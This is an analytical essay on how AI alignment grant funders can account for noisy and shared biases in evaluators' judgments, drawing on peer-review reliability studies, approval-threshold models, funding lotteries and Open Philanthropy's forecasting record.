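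The usual way of estimating reliability makes the problem worse, because it treats all the variation that the judges' scores share as real differences in value. In the example, true value contributes 1 to the shared variation and shared bias contributes 0.5, out of a total variation of 2.5. The estimated reliability of one adviser is 0.6, when the true figure is 0.4. For the average of five advisers the estimate is 0.88, and a funder who uses it will split the money 85/15. That is further from the right split than the 82/18 of a funder who measured nothing and assumed independence.

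Comparing advisers from different circles helps somewhat. If machine learning professors consistently score an agenda two points below the people who work on it, at least one group is biased about it. The funder still has to decide which, and any bias the two groups share stays hidden.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* attributes a similar rule to Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Under this rule, one finds forecasters who rarely agree and becomes more confident when they do. The commenter also imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from one guru. A head count would show a large majority for the guru's opinion, although only one person had formed it.

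### One outsider or a sixth expert

Suppose the funder with five advisers can add one more. A sixth person from the same circle lowers the error variance of the average from 0.70 to 0.67. An outsider who knows less about the subject but makes unrelated mistakes can lower it further. If the outsider's error variance is 3, twice that of an expert, and the funder gives the outsider's score a weight of about 19%, the combined error variance falls to 0.57. An outsider with an error variance of 1.75, slightly worse than an expert, would bring it down to 0.5. If the funder instead added only experts from the original circle, the variance would stay above 0.5 no matter how many joined.

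In this model, adding an independent outsider never reduces accuracy if the scores are weighted optimally, but the gain can be close to zero. Once the outsider's error variance exceeds 14, more than nine times an expert's, adding a sixth expert instead improves accuracy more. Most funders, though, are likely to use a plain average. In that case, the outsider is a better addition than a sixth expert only if the outsider's error variance is below 6.5, and above 7.7 the outsider makes the average less accurate than that of the original five. In general, adding one independent judge to a plain average of n others improves accuracy if the judge's error variance is less than (2n + 1) times that of the existing average.

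The whole gain depends on the outsider's errors being independent. An outsider who has the same total error variance of 3 but shares the circle's bias lowers the combined figure only to about 0.69, which is worse than adding a sixth expert. Someone from another country or discipline who prepared by reading the advisers' reports might well share that bias. Because the funder cannot observe error variances directly, it could also easily recruit a bad judge and excuse the bad judgments as a fresh perspective.

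### How many funders should have to approve

So far one funder has combined everyone's scores. Funders can also decide separately, and then the rule for turning their judgments into grants matters a great deal. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Their two extreme cases are a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy, in which any one member can approve it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) they added committees in which at least k of n members must approve. If each member independently approves a project with probability p, the chance of acceptance is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

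C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

Suppose five independent funders each approve a good project with probability 0.5 and a harmful one with probability 0.1. The best rule then depends on a single ratio from Sah and Stiglitz, the total harm from funding every bad project in the pool divided by the total benefit from funding every good one. At a ratio of 1, funding everything would do as much harm as good.

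| Approvals needed | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Best when the harm ratio is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 41% | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 8% | 0.5 to 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.9% | 4 to 39 |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 0.05% | 39 to 350 |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 0.001% | above 350 |

A majority rule funds no more good projects than a single funder would, but far fewer harmful ones. It is the best rule only when the harm in the pool is several times the benefit. These funders miss good projects more often than they approve harmful ones, so when harm and benefit are equal, requiring two approvals works best. If most failed alignment projects only waste the grant, the ratio of harm to benefit could be below 0.5, and the best rule would be to let any one funder go ahead.

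All five funders would have to read every proposal to vote on it. If proposals instead go from one funder to the next until one approves, an average of about two funders read a proposal for a good project and about four read one for a harmful project.

Having more funders raises a project's chance of getting any money, but not necessarily the average amount it gets. If every funder who approves contributes an equal share, a good project receives half of the possible total on average and a harmful one a tenth, just as with a single funder. The 97% and 41% chances of getting any money matter most when a small grant is enough to do most of the good or most of the damage, as it might be for a new researcher's first year or the publication of something dangerous.

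Shared errors weaken all these effects. Five funders who always agree behave like one, so every row of the table becomes 50% and 10%. When funders judge independently, one can fund a good project that the others have misjudged, but one can also fund a harmful project that the others have rejected.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse cases where several agents, who all care only about the common good, can each undertake an initiative alone. Each agent estimates the initiative's value with an independent error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate decides whether it goes ahead. As the group grows, the highest estimate becomes more inflated, even though the typical judgment, which Condorcet's theorem concerns, improves. If the initiative's true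 value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

One historical case is that of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and he thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

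The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an initiative. A large alignment project that needs money from all five funders in the table has a 3% chance of getting it even if the project is good.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. Agents can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, though some information is dangerous to share and people often still disagree afterwards. They can correct their own estimates by asking what the initiative is probably worth given that everyone else has judged it a bad idea. If the model's agents know how values and errors are distributed, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. Finally, agents can keep their opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". In the paper's calculations for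 five agents, a majority vote came close to the best possible result.

A group can remove its tendency to act too often by letting one person decide, even if that person is chosen for being the tallest. Giving all the money to one funder works for the same reason, but in both cases nothing protects the group from the decider's errors. Concentrating the money is therefore a poor remedy if the worry is that the main funder has a bias.

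A vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have been in that position but aren't, because they decided long ago that the initiative was a bad idea. Someone who thinks that most alignment research speeds up dangerous systems is unlikely to become an alignment grantmaker, so a poll of grantmakers would probably understate that view.

### The case for several funders anyway

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main historical objection to conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and it is unclear whether conformity would have done more good than harm. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept unilateral action below its best level in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the second point against them, arguing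 that loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better methods still discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further. Both sides rely on selected examples, which cannot show how often dissenters are right.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model and argues that the curse matters most where society has few later checks to catch mistakes, as with rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups. By contrast, he says a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Alignment grants don't necessarily all belong with future AI. Paying a theorist's salary for a year is like passing on the malaria drug, since others will read the work before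 anyone relies on it. A grant to build and release a more capable model as a test subject has fewer later checks.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that other funders could correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making some grants there independently. The second funder helped make up for Coefficient Giving's delay, but that delay concerned how much technical work to fund, so the example does not show that the two would differ about which agendas are sound.

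With the same approval probabilities as before and no voting, going from one funder to two raises the share of good projects funded from 50% to 75% and the share of harmful ones from 10% to 19%. Going from four to five adds only 3 percentage points to the share of good projects funded, but nearly 7 to the share of harmful ones. A few independent funders therefore provide most of the benefit, and many more would mostly add risk unless they coordinated.

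Commenters on the forum post *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggested ways for funders to coordinate without all having to like the same projects. A central team could screen out clearly harmful proposals and leave funders free to choose among the rest. Alternatively, funders could agree not to support anything most of them consider harmful, but still back projects that only one of them finds promising. Another commenter preferred to keep the number of AI safety grantmakers small and recruit people with different blind spots.

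The agreement about harm seems to work well in theory. Suppose each of the five funders recognises a harmful project as harmful with probability 0.7, and mistakes a good project for a harmful one with probability 0.05. If any funder may fund a project unless at least three of the five consider it harmful, they fund 97% of good projects and 12% of harmful ones. They would fund 41% of harmful projects if nobody could object. The probabilities are invented, and the rule works only if funders can distinguish harmful projects from merely unpromising ones.

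A voting threshold among five funders guards against harmful projects only if the funders' mistakes about harm are independent. Suppose that solving legible safety problems does harm by hastening releases, and that most funders dismiss this possibility for the same bad reason. All five might then approve a harmful project, and even requiring a unanimous vote would not stop it.

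## Experiments in which the same proposals are judged more than once

The examples so far use an invented reliability of 0.4. Science funders and conferences have measured actual reliability many times by having separate people judge the same proposals. If two such evaluations are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them equals their reliability. The most direct evidence on AI safety grants comes from one small experiment.

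### Six researchers and nine AI safety grants

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. The grants included $1.145 million for AI safety research at Berkeley and about $430,000 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. He asked the researchers to compare the grants by how much good each had done beyond what would have happened without it. They already knew something about how the projects had turned out, so their task was easier than a grantmaker's.

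Five of the six participants estimated the value of each grant in two ways. In the first, an app showed them pairs of grants, asked how many times more valuable one was than the other, and combined the answers into a single scale. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant from the same category, and then compared the reference grants with a common yardstick, one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They mostly gave 90% confidence intervals with both methods.

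In 19 of 45 cases, the two intervals that a person gave for the same grant did not overlap. For one participant, this happened with six of the nine grants. At least one interval in each of these pairs must exclude the true value, so at least 19 of the 90 intervals were wrong, about twice as many as one would expect from well-calibrated 90% intervals. Sempere suspects that some participants were estimating expected rather than actual values. That could explain why the intervals were so narrow, but not why one person's two answers were so far apart.

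Some of the noise in funding decisions comes from inconsistency in each evaluator's own judgments. A funder can reduce this noise without recruiting more evaluators by having each one estimate a grant's value in two different ways and averaging the results.

About a month later, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. All six intervals for the Oxford grant overlapped, although one ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost any other. Many participants thought one grant accounted for most of the total value and several others were close to worthless. They still disagreed about how much harm grants could have done.

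Sempere treats this convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, because the participants may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. He suggests having a separate group value the same grants to find out which. The result also calls for caution because he chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and gave everyone a briefing that contained some of his own opinions. In addition, one participant only read the notes of the discussion. The estimates before the discussion were means and those after it were medians, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how far the discussion moved people.

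These flaws make the final agreement nearly useless as evidence about shared bias. They matter less for the finding that people contradicted themselves, since hand-picking or briefing participants would not obviously cause that. Clumsy tools might have caused it, and one participant described the second method as painful to fill in. The exercise took an estimated 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant, so a large funder could easily repeat it with strangers and no briefing.

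### How much reviewers of science agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks about three scientists to score each grant application before a panel meets. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed these first scores for 2,076 applications of all qualities. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34. To get the reliability of an average of n reviewers with unrelated errors, one uses the Spearman–Brown formula:

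reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.34 and three reviewers, this gives 0.61. Erosheva and her colleagues found almost the same values, 0.37 and 0.64, for 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences.

The largest recent study gives somewhat lower estimates. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected about 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and published their analysis plan in advance. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and an application's average score had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

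Choosing better reviewers may not reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, although they had expected the specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may get the hardest applications. Removing every reviewer's consistent tendency to be strict or lenient would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. If alignment grantmakers are similar, teaching them all to use a scoring scale in the same way would not make them agree much more.

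Two other NIH experiments found much less agreement between reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers rated 25 applications and showed no agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. The average of three reviewers' scores had an estimated reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take an estimated 12 reviewers.

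NIH had eventually funded every proposal in both experiments, some only after revision. The experiments therefore lacked the truly weak applications, which reviewers find easiest to tell apart from the rest. Reliability falls when the real differences between proposals shrink and the noise stays the same. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only about the top two-thirds of their NIH applications, the estimated reliability dropped to zero. That result somewhat exaggerates the effect, because they picked the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they then estimated. Pier's and Forscher's teams used proposals that other reviewers had selected, which lowers the estimate less.

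The low figures are still correct for the choices those reviewers faced. Someone sorting every application that arrives can hope for a reliability of around 0.6 from three reviewers, but someone choosing among competent finalists may get only 0.2. A funder dividing money between established alignment agendas is probably closer to the second case.

Forscher's team also asked reviewers about separate qualities of each proposal. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. They agreed least about the significance of the research, where ranking proposals with a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 reviewers. The hardest question for an alignment funder is whether a line of research would matter if it succeeded, which is much closer to judging significance than to judging the applicant's record.

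High agreement does not always mean high reliability. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers of a large European grant programme agreed very well, and suggested this might be partly because most of the proposals were strong. If nearly every proposal gets a similar score, reviewers' scores will be close even if they cannot rank the proposals. One of the Norwegian funders had both the least disagreement of the four and the lowest reliability.

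### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. If both committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

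Decisions about the best papers were the most arbitrary. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar pattern in grant review, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best-scoring ones. A philanthropist who wants only the few most promising projects is therefore relying on evaluators' least consistent judgments.

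The two committees' average scores, before reviewers discussed the papers, correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.575 in 2021. These may be the most relevant figures because machine learning researchers also review much of the technical work in alignment.

The 2014 data also contain a hint of shared error. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from a model of all the reviewers' scores that, after adjusting for strictness, about half of the variation in a single score was common to all of that paper's reviewers. They treat this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores. But each committee's score averaged at least three reviewers, so if the common half had been the paper's real quality, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a correlation of 0.75 or more. The gap is about three standard errors. It could mean that reviewers on one committee influenced one another or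 shared views that the other committee did not hold. A funder who compared only the reviewers within one committee would then have mistaken those views for quality.

### What discussion does to agreement

Most funders have staff or panels discuss proposals rather than simply averaging independent scores, and the reviewers usually agree more afterwards. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested whether discussion makes the result more dependable by setting up four panels like those of the NIH. The panels had 42 experienced reviewers in total and drew on the same 25 cancer research applications. On each panel, three reviewers read each application in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications on video.

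The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.09 for the first scores to 0.67 for the final ones, but lowered agreement between panels from 0.23 to −0.05.

The three panels that discussed one application gave it average first scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3, and final scores of 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. The recordings give some idea of how such shifts happen. After three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4 for another application, the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for work with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5 within moments.

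Some of the agreement within panels followed from the rules, because members who had not reviewed an application were expected to keep their scores within the range the assigned reviewers had announced. The evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels is limited, because only 12 applications went to two or more panels, and all were fairly strong.

Larger experiments suggest that discussion makes little difference either way. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Pier's team also cites a Finnish experiment with two panels and 65 applications, in which discussion did not improve reliability.

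A funder should therefore not take agreement after a meeting as evidence that the group is right. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees were each unanimous on 24 papers but reached opposite verdicts. The same caution applies to the agreement among Sempere's participants after an hour's conversation. A funder can record everyone's scores before the meeting to measure noise accurately and still let the group exchange information.

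### Whether high scores predict good research

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to the number of references they contain, and so make the same bad decisions. Their paper adds that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, since consistent errors would shut out the same kind of work every time. If alignment funders' judgments vary randomly, an unpopular agenda will occasionally get a grant that a consistent group with the wrong framing would never make.

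To check whether review scores are valid, researchers need a measure of how the work turned out, and most use citations. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Better scores were still associated with better results after Li and Agha adjusted for the investigator's publication record, career stage and institution. *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* (Science News) reports that a score ten points worse was associated with a 19% lower chance of a high-impact publication and a 14% lower chance of a patent.

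Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only half of these grants, chosen by score, a grant that later turned out to be in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations at all.

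Neither team could observe what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money, so neither could measure how well reviewers screen out bad proposals. Fang's team narrowed the sample further, to the best-scoring fifth of applications. If scores follow a normal distribution, this cuts their standard deviation by more than half and shrinks any correlation with results. The usual correction would raise the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.19, which would still explain less than 4% of the variation in results.

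The wider range has its own problems. The poorly scored grants in Li and Agha's data were exceptions, which NIH may have funded because officials saw some other promise in them. If so, they probably did better than most applications with such scores would have, which makes the scores look less informative than they are. Fang and colleagues mention two biases that make the scores look more informative than they are. NIH often cut the budgets of the exceptions, which could have reduced their output. Over the decades, NIH also became more selective and papers attracted more citations, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

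The two findings are compatible because reviewers can separate weak proposals from strong ones but can barely rank the strong ones. Papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference followed the same pattern over the next seven years. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

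Citations are a poor guide to whether alignment research will work, though. They come from the same community as the reviewers, so if that community overrates an approach, it will get good scores and many citations. A correlation between scores and citations can therefore reflect either shared bias or good judgment.

### Drawing lots

Fang's team suggests that reviewers should pick out the best 20% of applications and let NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities. Forscher's team is also interested in lotteries among all proposals that meet a minimum standard. The Swiss National Science Foundation has a more selective method. It draws lots only between proposals that are too close to the funding line for the panel to tell them apart. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. It works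 as follows:

1. The members of a panel score the proposals.
2. A statistical model splits each score into an overall average, the quality of the proposal, the strictness or leniency of the person scoring, and leftover noise. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with an assumed distribution of quality and updates it with the scores. Noisy scores therefore shrink towards the average.
3. A computer generates thousands of sets of quality values that fit the scores and ranks the proposals within each set. A proposal's average position is its expected rank, and the middle half of its positions forms a 50% interval.
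4. If there is money for 20 proposals, the funding line is the expected rank of the twentieth.
5. The foundation funds every proposal whose interval lies entirely on the better side of the line and rejects every proposal whose interval lies entirely on the worse side. It spends the remaining money by drawing lots among the proposals whose intervals include the line.

Noisier scores make the lottery larger. Suppose there is enough money to fund a quarter of a large pool of proposals, and both true values and errors are normally distributed. If the panel's average score has a reliability of 0.6, the method funds about 13% of proposals outright, rejects 51%, and enters the other 36% in the draw. If the reliability is 0.4, it funds only 9% outright and rejects 38%, so more than half go into the draw, where each has a 31% chance of being funded.

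The draw is fair, but it leaves out useful information, because the higher-scored of two proposals is slightly more likely to be the better one even when the scores can't separate them with confidence. At a reliability of 0.4, proposals picked strictly by score would be 0.80 standard deviations better than average, and proposals picked by the Swiss method would be 0.58 better. If the errors in the scores are random, with no shared bias, a funder who cares only about results should still pick by score.

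Shared bias strengthens the case for a lottery, because a draw gives a proposal a chance even if every reviewer misjudged it in the same way. But all of these schemes limit the draw to proposals close to the funding line, so an agenda that the whole panel thinks hopeless never reaches it. An alignment funder who wanted insurance against a mistaken framing would have to set a much lower bar for entry, excluding only incompetent or harmful proposals.

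New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery to award its Explorer Grants. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants for these grants. Of those who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for the Explorer scheme, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant. In 2022 the British Academy began drawing lots among small-grant applications that pass a quality check, and it reported early on that awards were reaching a wider range of institutions and ethnic groups. These results show applicants' attitudes and who gets the money, but not whether lotteries fund better or worse research than panels do, which will take years of follow-up to learn.

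A lottery makes such follow-up easier. Because chance decides which of the similar proposals get money, a funder can compare winners with losers to learn what its grants achieve. It can also check whether higher-scoring winners did better than lower-scoring ones, across a wider range of scores than among the proposals NIH funds now.

### From measured agreement to a reliability for alignment

The table lists the measurements. The figures for a single reviewer at NeurIPS and in Forscher's experiment come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse, assuming three reviewers per committee.

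| Source | What reviewers judged | One reviewer | Average of a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosheva and colleagues | NIH applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS papers, 2014 | about 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | NeurIPS papers, 2021 | about 0.31 | 0.58 |
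| Forscher and colleagues | NIH proposals, all eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 |

When three to five reviewers judge a full range of proposals, their combined reliability is usually 0.5 to 0.65. These figures are too high if the reviewers share a bias. If bias made up a third of the variation they share, as in the example with five advisers, the range would be 0.33 to 0.43. Among finalists, the measured reliability is 0.2, even before any deduction for shared bias.

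For a small group judging alignment agendas, a plausible range is therefore 0.2 to 0.6, with 0.4 as a reasonable middle guess. In the two-agenda example, the best split is then between 60/40 and 77/23. A single evaluator probably does worse than 0.4. This matters for Coefficient Giving because the approver of a typical grant relies on the investigator's write-up, so their combined judgment is less reliable than that of two independent judges.

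Even this wide range could be wrong, because nobody has run these experiments on whole agendas. NIH reviewers compare projects within one field and mostly agree about what the field is trying to achieve, whereas evaluators of alignment agendas may disagree about what the problem is. If they do, their scores will agree less than those of NIH reviewers. Evaluators who all share a framing may agree more, but their agreement will be weaker evidence of the agendas' true value.

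Reliability could also be higher than the range suggests, because it depends on how much the things being judged really differ, and alignment agendas may differ enormously. A nine-point scale hides such differences, whereas most of Sempere's participants, who could use any numbers, put most of the value on one grant. Grantmakers also study a proposal for weeks or months, while a conference reviewer may spend an afternoon on a paper. It is unclear how much the extra time helps. In the Norwegian data, reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed less than others, but only by about 6% of the average disagreement.

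Funders also judge an agenda many times, once for each grant they consider within it. Random errors about individual projects partly cancel out across those decisions, so a funder's total spending on an agenda may be less noisy than any one of its grants. But an error in the funder's framing affects all the decisions in the same direction, so judging more proposals doesn't reduce it.

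## How well research outcomes are forecast

Reviewers who agree can all be wrong, so comparing a funder's written predictions with what happens is a better test of its judgment. Nobody can do this yet for the most important question, whether an alignment agenda will work on far more capable systems. But grantmakers have predicted what their grantees would achieve, and researchers have predicted which machine learning ideas would succeed. The accuracy of those predictions gives some idea of how much foresight a funder can expect.

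### The Brier score and its parts

Suppose a grantmaker makes 20 predictions about her grantees. She gives ten of them an 80% chance of coming true, and seven do. She gives the other ten a 20% chance, and three come true. Her Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability p that she stated and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = Σ (p − y)² / n

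Hers is 0.22. Lower scores are better: a perfect forecaster would get 0, and someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25. If the predictions are grouped by stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

- Base-rate uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. Here b is 0.5, so this part is 0.25. It depends on the questions, not on the forecaster's skill.
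- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The grantmaker said 80% when the frequency was 70%, and 20% when it was 30%. Both gaps are 0.1, so this part is 0.01.
- Resolution shows how well she separated events that would happen from events that would not. It is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. Both gaps are 0.2, so resolution is 0.04.

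If she learned to say 70% and 30% instead, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her score would improve only to 0.21. To do better, she would have to know more about which grantees will succeed. Someone who said 50% every time would also be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but would have no resolution, because those forecasts would not distinguish one grant from another.

In the two-agenda example, the funder who took unreliable scores at face value split the money 88/12 when 69/31 was right. This is a kind of calibration error. Shrinking the scores corrects it and lets the funder work out how much to hedge. Hedging less, with a split closer to 88/12, would be justified only if the scores had better resolution, meaning that they were better at separating good agendas from bad ones.

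### Open Philanthropy's record up to 2022

When Open Philanthropy's investigators wrote up a grant, they could add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the 2,850 predictions that staff had logged by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due. Staff had scored 743 of those as true or false and marked 115 as not assessed. They had not yet dealt with the other 487.

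| | The grantmaker above | Open Philanthropy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | about 0.004 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.037 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.217 |

The calibration error follows from the score and resolution that Prieto reports and from the 382 predictions that came true. The investigators were well calibrated overall, but their resolution was only about 15% of the maximum. They would have had the same resolution if they had split their predictions into two equal groups, one in which 71% of the events happened and one in which 32% did. Perfect calibration would have improved their score only to about 0.213.

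For comparison, Prieto cites a score of 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and 0.150 for the community on the forecasting site Metaculus. The comparison is loose because those forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers. Open Philanthropy's investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become well calibrated by thinking about the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution takes research into each question. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's forum version of the review suggested that investigators might also have picked the questions they were most unsure about, which would lower resolution regardless of their skill.

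The review's clearest warning is that predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight, so presumably five came true. Eight well-calibrated predictions at 95% would produce three or more failures less than 1% of the time, so the investigators were probably overconfident. But five successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 83%, so it is unclear how overconfident they were.

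In reply to a commenter, Open Philanthropy fitted a line to all ten points on its calibration curve. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and the 95% interval ran from 0.77 to just under 1, which suggests mild overconfidence in general. This result depends partly on one point based on eight predictions, which the fit weighted as heavily as points based on 40 or more.

### What the investigators predicted

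These results are more than four years old and provide little evidence about alignment research. They pool predictions from all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including predictions about cage-free pledges by egg buyers and trials of COVID-19 vaccines. In about a quarter of its focus areas, predictions scored no better than guessing the same probability every time would have. The investigator who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have interpreted ambiguous outcomes generously. Staff often left predictions about active grants unscored until renewal, so the 743 scored predictions may not be typical of the rest.

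Most of Prieto's examples concern milestones, such as hiring staff or recruiting partners. A grantee can meet them all while working on the wrong problem. Two come closer to measuring the value of the work, but both rely on the opinions of people on the funder's side. One investigator gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

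Suppose an investigator and the trusted expert both overrate an agenda because they share an alignment framing. The investigator gives each of four grants a 75% chance of earning the expert's praise, and the expert praises three. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even if none of the work will help. The shared bias could even improve resolution, since people who think alike can more easily predict each other's opinions. A funder could make such forecasts more informative by naming, in advance, an expert who doubts the agenda.

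Investigators also chose their own questions. One commenter worried that they would choose easy or unimportant ones, and suggested that a colleague who had read the write-up pose the questions instead. Open Philanthropy replied that it was trying something similar but expected the practice to be hard to expand, because colleagues lacked context, investigators lacked time to supply it, and most of the information was confidential.

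About half of the predictions were for less than two years ahead, and only 13% were for four years or more. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the rest, but this may be because investigators avoided distant questions that seemed hard.

Older long-range forecasts are not much help either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could learn from. Many were too vague to score. For instance, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 didn't specify what would count. Others lacked probabilities or a simple method to compare them with. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance on questions mostly about events three to five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. The question of whether an alignment agenda will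 work on future systems is at least as distant as most of these and harder to state precisely.

### Experts predicting research results

Studies of AI research come closer to a grantmaker's problem, because someone has carried out the ideas and measured the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) showed experts pairs of ideas from papers on language models, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority was right on 22 of them (48.9%). Even the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, was right only 60% of the time.

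Experts may still have some foresight despite this result. The sample is small, and a panel that was right 60% of the time in the long run would do this badly on 45 pairs about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as challenging, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each, whereas a grant investigator may spend months. But the result is evidence against relying on quick expert polls, even when five people decide by majority vote.

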